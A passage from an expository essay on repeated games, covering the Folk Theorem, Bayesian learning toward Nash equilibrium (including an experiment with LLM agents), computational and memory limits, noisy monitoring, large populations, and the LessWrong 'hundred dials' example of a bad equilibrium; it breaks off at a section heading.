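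Aumann and Brandenburger do not explain how anyone comes by such knowledge, and stress that their framework is a language for describing players, not advising them. Their one everyday example is a woman buying a car, who may know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain and so know what he expects of her. They do not put much weight on this example. A survey of this literature, *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, concludes that such justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfactory, partly because of its doubts about common priors. The online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* objects that most real decision-makers, from corporations to participants in arms races, have conflicting beliefs or no common prior at all.

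### When everyone knows that everyone is rational

Perhaps very rational players could work out each other's strategies by thought alone. Colman examines this idea under game theory's usual assumptions. The players maximise expected utility, and the game's rules, its payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge. Whatever one player can deduce about the game, the other can deduce too.

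An argument by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that if such a game has exactly one rational solution, that solution must be a Nash equilibrium, because each player would foresee the other's part in it and choose the best reply. But a game with several equilibria may have no single rational solution, so the argument may not apply to it.

In Colman's test case, two players each choose H or L without communicating. They get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing otherwise. Almost anyone would choose H, but Colman, extending an argument by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, contends that ideally rational players have no reason to. H is the better choice for me only if you are likely to choose it, and you are in the same position. Each of us therefore needs a reason to expect the other to choose H before having a reason to choose it, and the fact that we both prefer 6 to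 3 doesn't provide one.

One natural reason to choose H is that its best result beats the best from L, while the worst results are the same. Colman replies by changing one number, so that the second player gets 7 for choosing L against H. L is then better for the second player whatever the first does, so the first player, who can see this, should also choose L. The "best result" reasoning would still lead the first player to choose H and earn nothing.

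Another answer is to treat the other player's choice as a coin toss, which makes H worth 3 and L only 1.5. Colman objects that if this reasoning were sound, the other player would know about it and choose H for certain, which contradicts the coin-toss assumption. The objection shows that players cannot hold the coin-toss belief when their reasoning is common knowledge, but it gives no reason to avoid H. Without that common knowledge, a player still has an ordinary reason to choose H if they think the other is at least one-third likely to choose it, so imperfect players may find H more easily than idealised ones.

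Many theorists add the principle that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, rational players will choose it. The popular claim would then hold for the choice between grim trigger and constant low bids, since both firms prefer 30 to 10. But best responses and common knowledge do not imply this principle. It also does not apply where the players rank the equilibria differently, as when the bidding firms could settle on a cycle that gives B most of the profit or on one that gives most of it to A.

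### Learning from play

If players cannot deduce each other's strategies, they can at least observe each other as the game repeats. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider an infinitely repeated game in which each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule during play, and always chooses what is best given those beliefs. They prove that if the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players really use, the players come to predict the future course of play accurately, and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

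This is the closest the literature comes to proving that rational agents who interact for long enough settle into a particular kind of behaviour. The compatibility condition, which later authors call a grain of truth, requires that no player initially rule out anything that can happen. Assigning even a tiny probability to the truth is enough.

The firms may still end up in the price war, however. Suppose the two firms with a δ of 0.9 each start out 97% sure that the other always bids low, and give a 3% chance to its following grim trigger. As the earlier sum showed, each bids low in the first round. Each then sees the other's low bid, which a grim-trigger firm would not have made, so each becomes certain that the other always bids low, and both bid low for ever. Every condition of the theorem holds. Each firm gave a large probability to the other's true strategy, and from the second round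 on their forecasts are perfect. But they never find out how the other would have answered a high bid in round one, because neither made one. If each had started with 7% instead of 3%, both would have bid high and gone on doing so.

The grain of truth is also hard to secure. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reports that Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that players often cannot both keep such open-minded beliefs and respond perfectly to them after every possible history. Roughly, the strategies that a player can learn to predict may not overlap with the strategies that are optimal. In 2022 Norman avoided much of the difficulty by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, though an impossibility remains for games with certain adversarial payoffs. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary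 and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the first set of conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's condition is only sufficient.

Kang extends this line of work to AI agents built on large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. The earlier theorems do not cover these agents because their choices are partly random and often depart from expected-utility maximisation. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and its plans eventually come arbitrarily close to a best response to those beliefs on the path that play actually takes, even if it makes mistakes early on.

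Kang then shows that a rather crude procedure can satisfy the second condition. The agent picks one possible strategy for the other player at random, with probabilities matching its beliefs, and responds as if that guess were certain. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such draws would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and 10% of another loses at most 0.18, and one with beliefs of 99% and 1% loses at most about 0.02. The loss shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

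Kang proves that, from some round onwards, such agents play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof for this procedure assumes that everyone sees every move, that each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the other's true one, and that play eventually rules out any strategy on the list that would call for a different response. The proof does not cover games like rock-paper-scissors. A simpler agent, which predicts only the other's next move and responds to it, reaches an equilibrium of the stage game, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

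To test the theory, Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small openly available language model, play five repeated games against each other, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game between firms timing their sales promotions, and a game between a seller who may supply shoddy goods and a buyer who may walk away. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 3/4 chance of another round each time after that, and Kang ran each combination of game and method 20 times. The model chose directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the other copy's next move and responded to it, or used the sampling procedure to plan ahead. The theory implied that agents using next-move prediction would often reach a stage-game equilibrium but would generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. It implied that the sampling agents would do both, even when they had to learn the payoffs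 from noisy private observations. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed these predictions.

In the cooperative results, the sampling agents chose their guesses from a short menu of strategies that Kang had drawn up, and the prediction that they would reach a particular cooperative equilibrium applied only once Kang had made it easier to select among equilibria. Both players were also copies of one model. The experiment is good evidence that planning agents can sustain a cooperative arrangement that is already available to them. How they arrive at one is a separate problem, which the theorem leaves open because permanent mutual defection is equally consistent with its conclusion.

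### Rationality as whatever succeeds

Some defenders of the popular claim mean something different by "rational". One example is *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 discussion on the forum LessWrong of a post linking self-modification to cooperation between AI programs. One participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake its source code and so neither could trust the other. Another answered that war wastes resources, so "sufficiently rational agents" would agree on who would probably win and divide the resources accordingly.

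Others pressed the second participant on what this meant. One cited the political scientist James Fearon, who attributed wars between rationally led states almost entirely to private information and the inability to make binding commitments. The participant replied that the bar for "sufficiently rational" was high, "closer to the mathematical ideal of rationality than to humans", and that agents who met it should be able to commit themselves in advance. This assumes away one of Fearon's two causes of war. When asked how anyone could be sure the other side was rational, the participant agreed that irrational agents could cause all sorts of waste but said the claim was only about sufficiently rational ones. The participant added that an idea of rationality that led agents to miss their mutual interest would be predictably suboptimal, "so it shouldn't be called 'rationality'".

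With that definition, the popular claim cannot be false, because any agents who fail to reach a good outcome count as not rational enough. It also cannot be used to predict what a particular pair of agents will do, since we can only tell whether they are rational by seeing the outcome.

The definition still has some merit, because if an agent could adopt a different decision rule and foresees that it would do better, that is a fair criticism of its present rule. But the criticism doesn't extend so easily to two agents. In a price war, the firms could do better together, but neither can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. Calling both irrational blames each for something neither controls. The participant's argument therefore needs a further premise, that ideal agents can always find a way to change their strategies jointly. This is a substantive claim about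 commitment and communication, and it may be true of some agents, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "rational". The same participant conceded that bargaining between AIs was "a very hard problem and we know almost nothing about it".

### What precision costs

Theorists have given each of the four conditions at least one exact meaning, but each has narrowed the claim. "Rational" can mean a Bayesian learner whose beliefs contain a grain of truth, and the guarantee is then eventual play close to some Nash equilibrium. *Bayesian learning and convergence to Nash equilibria without common priors* uses a weaker condition than Kalai and Lehrer's and gets only a subjective equilibrium, in which each player responds well to beliefs that may be wrong about things that never happen. The players' beliefs converge to this equilibrium, but their actions may not.

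"Long enough" means that the discount factor δ has reached the threshold at which cooperation becomes possible. "Enough resources" can mean a specific limit on memory and processing speed, as in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). That paper's result covers only agents that can write proofs about themselves and one another.

One exact version of self-modification lets each player hand its decision to a program that can read the other players' programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) credits Tennenholtz with a 2004 theorem that such players, even if they meet only once, can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. In the bidding game, steady cooperation and an average payoff of 1.02 each are therefore both possible without repetition.

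## How much memory, computation and information do the players need?

"Enough resources" is the vaguest condition in the popular claim. The Folk Theorem assumes that players have the resources they need, but theorists have also studied players with limited computing power, memory, information or ability to survive a punishment. Some of these limits make cooperation easier.

### Finding an equilibrium

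Before players can follow an equilibrium, someone has to find one. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. By this standard, finding a Nash equilibrium of a game played once seems intractable, even with two players and even if the equilibrium need only be approximate, meaning that nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. The problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. A fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) reports a wide belief that no such method exists.

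Repetition creates many more equilibria, which should make one easier to find, and with two players it does. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) turns the Folk Theorem into a fast algorithm for two-player games with long-run average payoffs. The theorem's punishment holds a deviator to the minmax payoff. With two players this is easy to compute because the punisher tries only to keep the deviator's payoff down, which makes the punishment a zero-sum game, and fast methods exist for solving those.

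With three players, two punishers must randomise separately against the third, which is much harder to plan. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows this with a game built from a map with n regions. Two punishers each name a region and one of three colours. The third player wins by choosing a punisher and guessing the region they named, or if the punishers give one region two colours or two neighbouring regions the same colour. If three colours are enough to colour the map with no neighbouring regions matching, the punishers can agree on such a colouring, each pick a region at random and hold the third player to a payoff of 1/n. Otherwise the third player can always get slightly more. Computing the minmax payoff precisely would therefore reveal whether three colours are enough, and nobody knows a fast general method for answering that question.

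Players might still find some equilibrium without computing the minmax payoff. To rule out a fast general method for this too, Borgs and colleagues add a kibitzer, an onlooker who gives unwanted advice, to a two-player game. In each round the kibitzer names one player and another move that player could have made. If the move would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. These transfers are the only payoffs. In the bidding game, if both firms bid high, the kibitzer can point out that A would have earned 5 instead of 3 and collect 2. The kibitzer can profit unless both bid low, which is the stage game's equilibrium.

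The transfers always add up to 0, and each of the three players can guarantee at least 0 by playing a best reply to the others. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives everyone exactly 0, so the two original players must play an equilibrium of their own game in every round. A fast method for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games would therefore also find equilibria of two-player games played once. Borgs and colleagues show that the same holds for approximate equilibria.

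This result concerns a method that works for every game, however many moves the players have. Some special cases are easier. Three construction firms can see at once that constant low bidding is an equilibrium, and *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) gives a fast method for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players if they move in turn.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute its implications. They argue that if players have limited computing power, an equilibrium need only deter deviations that such players could compute. Unlike Borgs and colleagues, they also let players remember the results of earlier computations. With these two changes, and assuming that secure encryption exists, they can find an approximate equilibrium quickly for any fixed number of players.

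The punishers overcome their difficulty by sharing a random signal that the offender cannot see. Suppose two punishers each choose heads or tails, and the offender wins 1 if their choices differ or if the offender guesses the side they both chose. If the punishers randomise separately, their best strategy is to toss fair coins, and the offender wins three times in four. If they share a secret coin toss, they can always match, and the offender wins only half the time. They then act as a single opponent, so the punishment is as easy to compute as in a two-player game.

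The players have no private channel, so they have to share the secret through their moves in the game itself. The strategy has three phases:

1. Everyone follows an agreed sequence of moves.
2. If someone deviates, the other players use their moves as a code, with some moves standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Each announces a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but only its owner can use to decrypt one. One punisher then picks a random number and sends it to each of the others in encrypted form.
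3. The punishers feed this number into a function that produces a random-looking sequence, and use the sequence to coordinate their punishment.

The offender sees every move but cannot decrypt the number. Halpern and colleagues also construct a version with believable threats by limiting the length of punishments and changing the key often.

This solution works only if the offender's computing power is limited, since an offender who could break the encryption would foresee the punishers' moves. According to *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020), some games also have strategies that a computer program can follow but to which no program is a best response. The same paper restates the Folk Theorem with strategies that programs can follow, so the players can avoid this problem if they already expect a suitable equilibrium.

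### Remembering and counting

A player using grim trigger needs to remember only whether anyone has ever defected. Theorists measure how much memory a strategy needs by representing it as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, and counting the states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next, given the other player's move. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing, while constant defection needs only one.

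Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, credit Abraham Neyman with showing in 1985 that limits on complexity can support cooperation even when the players know which round is last. In the hundred-round bidding game, for example, the only profitable deviation from grim trigger is to undercut in the last round, which earns 302 instead of 300. An automaton that sees a high bid in every round can recognise the hundredth only by entering a new state each time, which takes 100 states. If neither firm can have more than 99, the latest it can undercut is round 99, which earns exactly 300. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium for the whole game, but it stops being one if the firms can have 100 states. Limits on human memory need not have the same effect.

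Memory has a different effect when players can use as many states as they like but prefer to use fewer. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model, players care first about their average payoff and then about having as few states as possible. Grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium, because the punishment state is never used as long as both cooperate. Either player can drop it and get the same payoff with a simpler machine that always cooperates, but the other player could then defect without being punished.

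Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed in 1988 that players can still sustain cooperation by using their punishment states at the start. In the bidding game, both firms could bid low for two rounds and then bid high for as long as the other does, returning to the beginning after any departure from this pattern. An automaton that always bids high would keep the other firm bidding low, so neither firm can save states by skipping the opening.

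Muhammad and Joseph calculate how expensive states can become before various equilibria disappear. They subtract a fixed cost per state from a player's long-run average payoff. The pattern just described needs three states, so at a cost of λ per state each firm earns 3 − 3λ. A firm that always bids low needs one state and earns 1, 1 and 5 in turn, as the other firm keeps returning to the start. This averages 7/3 − λ, which is more attractive if λ is above 1/3. No other opening supports lasting high bids at a higher cost. Their formulas give these thresholds for the bidding game:

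| Cost per state | What is no longer possible |
|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | Some of the payoffs that the Folk Theorem allows |
| Above 1/3 | Lasting high bids by both firms in a Nash equilibrium |
| Above a threshold between 1 and 1.5 | Any semi-perfect equilibrium except constant low bidding |
| Above a threshold between 1 and 2 | Any Nash equilibrium except constant low bidding |

The threshold in the first row is 0 because any cost limits how many states are worth having. Only finitely many automata fit within that limit, while the Folk Theorem allows infinitely many payoffs. Rubinstein's stricter standard, semi-perfect equilibrium, also requires that no player wants to switch to another automaton partway through the game. This rules out lasting mutual cooperation at any positive cost, because the players would discard their opening states as soon as they had used them.

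Taking turns can survive at higher costs than steady cooperation. One firm bids high while the other bids low, and they swap roles every round, so each averages 2.5. Both states are in constant use, so a firm that drops one loses more than it saves unless the cost exceeds 1. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that the two uncertain thresholds in the table are both exactly 1 in a game like this one, and a computer search of small automata supports the conjecture.

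These results depend on how one measures complexity and stability. Muhammad and Joseph report that Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, who also counted the transitions between states, found that only stage-game equilibria survived, which would mean a permanent price war. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, using a standard based on evolutionary stability, found that players must reach the highest joint payoff. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, note that Rubinstein's results fail with even slight noise. Players then have a reason to keep the punishment state, because occasional mistakes lead them to use it.

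### Seeing what the others did

Noise is a common problem because people often have only rough evidence of what others did. Suppose the two firms learn each other's bids only from reports, each wrong 5% of the time, and cannot infer the truth from their earnings. Monitoring is public if both see the same reports, say in a city newsletter. If they start a permanent price war the first time the newsletter reports a low bid, a false report will end their cooperation after about ten rounds on average. With a δ of 0.9, cooperating is then worth about 20.7 to each firm, compared with 30 if the reports were always right.

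A shorter price war wastes less. If the firms bid low for two rounds after a bad report and then go back to cooperating, cooperation is worth about 27.1 and the threat still deters undercutting, but one round is too short to deter it. Both firms know during these price wars that nobody cheated, but they have to fight them anyway, because otherwise a firm could undercut and blame the newsletter.

Monitoring is private if each firm gets its own report, which the other does not see. Suppose both follow grim trigger and A's first report shows a low bid from B. A expected B to bid high, so A concludes the report is wrong. At a δ of 0.9, A gets about 20.7 from ignoring the report and returning to grim trigger but only about 14.0 from starting a price war, so it prefers to ignore the report. But if A ignores such reports, B can undercut without punishment. Strategies that work with public reports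 can thus fail with private ones, even if the reports are equally accurate.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reviews versions of the Folk Theorem that allow for both kinds of noise. With public monitoring, the theorem holds if the signals make each player's deviations statistically detectable and distinguishable from anyone else's. The signals can be almost uninformative if the players are patient enough, because a large change in future payoffs makes up for weak evidence.

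Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, measure how patient players must be to cooperate. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and lone defection pays 2 to the defector and −1 to the other player. If reports are right 51% of the time and δ is 0.9, their formula implies that a player can cooperate in at most about 3% of rounds, with earlier rounds counting for more. The limit rises to about 36% at a δ of 0.99, and at 0.999 the formula no longer restricts cooperation. The limit applies to every Nash equilibrium, whether the reports are public or private.

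### When the group is large

As the number of players grows, a fixed amount of information leaves less about each one. Standard versions of the Folk Theorem avoid this problem by fixing the number of players and then making δ as high as necessary. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, let both vary together and assume that each player's action has a somewhat random result. They compare the discount rate, 1 − δ, with the amount of information that monitoring provides per player in each round. If the discount rate is large by comparison, every equilibrium is close to one in which players consider only their immediate gain. If it is small enough by comparison, a folk theorem holds for some kinds of monitoring.

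One such kind is random auditing, which fully reveals the actions of a few randomly chosen players in each round. Suppose inspectors audit 10 of 1,000 firms per round, cheating gains a firm 1, and a firm caught cheating loses 2 in every later round. The expected loss is 0.01 × 2δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.98. With 10,000 firms and the same 10 audits, δ must be at least about 0.998.

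Punishing everyone at once works far worse. Suppose all the firms start a price war if the total number of low bids seems too high. This total fluctuates randomly, so one firm's cheating will rarely push it over the limit. A limit close to the usual total would make cheating riskier but cause constant price wars. A higher limit makes price wars rare, but the chance that one firm's cheating will trigger one then shrinks almost exponentially as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that collective punishment requires implausible patience in large groups. They note that the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers, instead monitors individual members' sales and uses searches, fines and seizures.

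Collective punishment can work in theory when members of a large population meet in random pairs, cannot recognise one another and see only what their current partner does. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which each player cooperates until meeting a defector and then defects against everyone. One defection eventually spreads through the whole population and harms the person who started it enough to deter patient players.

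Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* how fragile such cooperation is. They assume that each player may be a "bad" type who always defects. If there are 100 bad players and an ordinary player copies them, the others face the same behaviour as if that player were the 101st bad type. When the number of bad players is uncertain enough, 100 and 101 are almost equally likely, so copying them hardly changes how the others can be expected to behave. But defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating against the same behaviour. Ordinary players therefore rarely cooperate, and almost everyone defects in every equilibrium.

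Unlike the earlier results, this one holds however patient the players are. Suppose a million firms meet in random pairs to play the bidding game, and each independently has a 1% chance of being a bad type. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula, the average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at most about 1.07, compared with 3 under universal cooperation. The argument needs uncertainty about the number of bad players. If everyone knew that this number was even, for example, players might be able to detect an additional defector.

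The problem is less severe if players recognise one another. Pairs that meet often can use grim trigger with each other and ignore everyone else. If they meet too rarely for this, a few bad players again destroy cooperation, but Wolitzky reports that gossip can restore it. Partners who tell each other about the rest of the population share much more information than either could gather alone.

Records can also substitute for personal experience. Clark and colleagues study a very large population in which each player sees only a record of a partner's own past actions. This record does not show whether a player defected to exploit a cooperator or to punish a cheat. In the bidding game, a firm gains 2 by undercutting a high bidder but only 1 by bidding low against a low bidder. It will therefore cooperate with a cooperator only if the damage to its record from a low bid costs it at least 2,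 but it will punish a defector only if the same damage costs it at most 1. These conditions contradict each other. Clark and colleagues prove that in games like this, constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player's choice is better than every alternative.

Cooperation is possible in some games where defecting gains a player sufficiently more against a defector than against a cooperator. Clark and colleagues propose a tolerant form of grim trigger that sets a limit on the number of defections in a player's record. Players within the limit cooperate with anyone who is not far over it. Those just over the limit cooperate with everybody, even defectors, and those far over it always defect. Because the middle group does not retaliate, its members do not add to their records, which stops punishments from setting off more punishments. If players can erase their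 records, however, cooperation becomes impossible.

Adding a little context to a player's record helps more than making the record longer. Wolitzky describes a folk theorem for records that include what a player's past partners did as well as the player's own actions. Such records can show that a defection was a justified punishment, so punishing a cheat need not harm the punisher's reputation.

### Surviving the punishment

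The players must also be able to last through a punishment. The standard model has a fixed set of players who add up their discounted payoffs, so a long run of zeros lowers a player's total but cannot make them go bankrupt or leave. When Colin punished Rowena for dividing money greedily, both earned nothing for at least 13 rounds. If Colin could afford only five rounds without income, his threat would fail, however patient he was.

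A richer firm might even welcome a price war. Suppose the two bidding firms each have costs of 2 per round, B has savings of 5, and a firm left alone in the market earns 5 per round before costs. If A undercuts B in the first round and B retaliates, B loses 2 in that round and 1 in each later round, so it runs out of money after four rounds. A gains 3, loses 1 in each of the next three rounds, and then earns 3 a round for ever. With a δ of 0.9, this is worth about 20.2 to A, while cooperating is worth 10. If B could not go bankrupt, undercutting would be worth −6 to A, and grim trigger would deter it.

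Leaving can also let a cheat escape punishment. Wolitzky considers a large population in which partners can separate at any time and find new ones who know nothing about their past. If all new partners cooperated from the start, a cheat could exploit one after another. New partners can prevent this by defecting for a while before cooperating, so that starting again lowers a cheat's payoff. In the bidding game with a 0.9 chance of surviving each round, two opening rounds of low bids are enough to deter cheating, but one is not. With two, the average payoff is about 2.62 instead of 3.

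Online markets face a similar problem when sellers with bad ratings can return under new names. Wolitzky notes that one remedy is to give all newcomers, including honest ones, worse terms at first.

The option to refuse a deal can also support cooperation, because refusing to trade with a cheat, unlike defecting against them, is easy to tell apart from cheating. According to Wolitzky, this removes Clark and colleagues' problem with simple records if refusing gives a lower payoff than mutual cooperation and a higher one than mutual defection.

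## How can rational players be held in an outcome that is bad for all of them?

The bad equilibria described so far involve some conflict of interest. In a price war, each firm bids low because its rival would profit from a high bid. In the cycle that leaves A with an average of 1.2, B gains at A's expense. Repetition can also trap players who all want exactly the same thing. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a LessWrong post, describes an example that had baffled many of the forum's readers.

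### A hundred dials

A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. In every round, the temperature in the prison, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the hundred settings. The heat hurts but never injures or kills, so the rounds continue forever. Every prisoner wants only to keep the temperature as low as possible.

If the prisoners set their dials only once, each chooses 30, because turning a dial down by one degree cools the prison by a hundredth of a degree, whatever the others do. Unlike in the bidding game, the stage game's only equilibrium is also the best outcome for everyone.

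Now suppose that the players repeat the game and all expect one another to follow a rule. The rule is that everyone sets their dial to 99, but if anyone sets a dial lower than the rule requires, everyone sets 100 in the next round. After a round in which everyone obeys, they go back to 99.

A prisoner who turns the dial to 30 while the other 99 stay at 99 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees, to 98.31, for one round. The next round is then at 100, one degree hotter than it would have been. The prisoner gains nothing by deviating if the discount factor δ is at least 0.69.

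The prisoners must also be willing to carry out the punishment. If one of them sets 30 when everyone should set 100, the temperature is 99.3, which is 0.7 lower. But this also breaks the rule, so the next round is at 100 again instead of 99. Obeying is at least as good if δ is at least 0.7. The rule has only these two situations, so the arrangement is subgame-perfect for any δ of 0.7 or more.

The figure of 99.3 is also the minmax temperature. A prisoner who sets 30 keeps the prison at or below 99.3 degrees, even if all the others set 100. A permanent 99 degrees is slightly cooler, so it counts as individually rational.

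Less patient prisoners can suffer nearly as much. One round at 100 is enough to enforce a steady temperature of T if δ × (100 − T) is at least 0.7, which gives these limits:

| δ | Hottest steady temperature that one round at 100 can enforce |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 97.2 |
| 0.5 | 98.6 |
| 0.7 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 99.2 |

The threat is effective because each prisoner controls only a hundredth of the temperature and the others control the rest. It would be stronger in a bigger prison. With a thousand dials, a prisoner who deviates alone lowers the temperature by at most 0.07 of a degree, and the rule works at 99 for any δ of at least 0.07. Large groups found it hard to enforce cooperation when they had little information about each member, but here everyone can see every dial.

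### Why would anyone punish a benefactor?

A prisoner who turns the dial down helps everyone, so many readers could not see why anyone would retaliate. One commenter on the post concluded that the arrangement cannot be subgame-perfect.

The commenter is right about the version of the rule in that post, where a single deviation leads everyone to set 100 for ever. After that, nothing a prisoner does can change what the others do later, so each gains 0.7 a round by turning the dial to 30 and has no reason to carry out the punishment.

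The one-round rule survives the objection because the prisoners still have something to lose after a deviation. A prisoner doesn't need to resent the offender to set 100. The others will set 100 anyway, and setting 30 would bring another round at 100 instead of a return to 99. Everyone feels the same temperature, so, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's three-player game, nobody can be rewarded separately for punishing, but here the return to 99 is enough of a reward.

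But the motive depends on each prisoner being very sure that the others will obey. If somebody else breaks the rule in the same round, the next round will be at 100 whatever this prisoner does. So if a prisoner thinks this has probability q, obeying helps only with probability 1 − q, and in a punishment round it is worthwhile only if δ(1 − q) is at least 0.7. At a δ of 0.9, q can be no more than about 22%, and even at a δ of almost 1 it can be no more than 30%. With 99 other prisoners, a 22% chance that someone disobeys means a chance of about a quarter of one per cent for each. If the others are more likely than that to disobey, the best reply is to turn the dial down.

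Another commenter suggested that the prisoners might have come to expect such obedience because the prison was once freezing. A high setting would then have helped everyone, and the penalty for low settings might have outlived its purpose. Taboos on harmless acts might last in the same way, particularly where people risk punishment just for discussing them.

### Rebels who act together

If two prisoners agree to keep their dials at 30 whatever happens, the temperature is 97.62 in the first round and 98.6 in every later round if the other 98 punish them for ever. Even then, everyone, including the two prisoners, is better off than at 99.

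Some standards stricter than Nash equilibrium exclude such cases. In a strong Nash equilibrium, the standard Aumann used in 1959, no group of players can gain by deviating together. This is arguably too strict, since a group might agree on a deviation that some of its members would then betray. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only those joint deviations that no member or smaller group within the coalition would want to abandon. Neither of the two rebels would want to abandon their pact, because as long as one keeps to 30, the punishment never ends, and the other saves 0.7 a round by also keeping to 30. The dial rule therefore fails both standards.

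A single rebel may be enough to end the bad outcome. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a follow-up post, considers a prisoner who sets 30 in every round regardless of the consequences. The rule then requires everyone else to set 100 for ever. Since no harsher penalty exists, they lose nothing by disobeying, and each of them saves 0.7 of a degree by turning the dial down, so the temperature falls to 30. Compared with 99, the rebel endures an extra 0.3 of a degree a round until the others follow, and 69 degrees less a round after that.

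Defiance works only if the others believe that the rebel will persist. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, everyone treats each deviation as a lapse and expects the rebel to obey in the next round. That belief would be strange after fifty rounds of defiance, but the definition of equilibrium allows it.

Prisoners who can talk to one another have a further way out. In the simplest definition, an equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that all of them would rather swap for another situation under the same equilibrium. The rule of setting 99 fails this test, because at the start of a punishment round all hundred prisoners would rather forget the offence and set 99. Every other threat fails for the same reason. A punishment that makes one prisoner hotter makes them all hotter, so they would all agree to skip it. Without punishments, nobody has a reason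 to set anything but 30.

Grim trigger in the bidding game fails the same test, because both firms would rather resume high bids than fight an endless price war. But a different punishment passes. A firm that has undercut its rival bids high for one round while the rival bids low. The rival earns 5 in that round, so it has no wish to skip the punishment, and the plan deters undercutting if δ is at least 2/3. Renegotiation thus rules out the terrible equilibria in the prison but still allows the firms to cooperate. This result assumes that players can always agree to switch to something they all prefer, which is the same extra premise that the popular claim needed.

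Learning is another possible escape. A reader of the post simulated agents that always set 30, always set 100, followed the rule or chose at random. Each agent occasionally picked a new strategy, favouring those that had done better. In all ten runs, every agent was setting 30 within 10,000 steps. However, the agents started with random strategies, so many would have been breaking the rule from the beginning, and the others would have gained nothing by obeying it. The simulation shows that such learners are unlikely to reach the bad equilibrium from a random start. Another reader asked the harder question of how long they would take to leave it if they all started there. Prisoners who begin by firmly expecting obedience will see it in every round, just as the firms in Kalai and Lehrer's setting could learn to predict a price war perfectly.

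### Milder versions are harder to escape

The rule at 99 is easy to break because one prisoner's disobedience triggers the full penalty, leaving no further penalty to deter the others. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* shows how to prevent this by starting at a lower temperature. In one version, everyone begins at 89, and each prisoner who disobeys in one round raises the required setting by one degree in the next, up to 100.

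Suppose five prisoners set 30 permanently. The other 95 set 94, and the temperature is 90.8, so the five have made everyone worse off, including themselves. None of the 95 has a reason to join them if δ is at least about 0.67. Turning a dial from 94 to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.64 of a degree now, but in the next round the 95 set their dials a degree higher, which makes that round 0.95 of a degree hotter.

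The same rule with other starting points gives these numbers:

| Everyone starts at | Permanent rebels needed to use up the penalty | Permanent rebels needed to gain even if nobody joins them |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 2 |
| 89 | 11 | 16 |
| 79 | 21 | 31 |
| 70 | 30 | 43 |

The method reaches its limit at about 70 degrees. With 30 rebels, only 70 prisoners can turn their dials up, so a one-degree rise adds 0.7 degrees to the average, no more than a prisoner saves by going from 100 to 30. An even milder trap would require penalties in bigger steps. Close to this limit, the prisoners must also be very patient, with a δ of about 0.97.

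The objection that real people would quickly escape is therefore convincing for 99 degrees but much weaker for 70. At 70, someone who wants to escape needs dozens of others to act at the same time. If fewer join in, conditions get worse for everyone, which looks like evidence that the rule was sensible.

### Punishing those who will not punish

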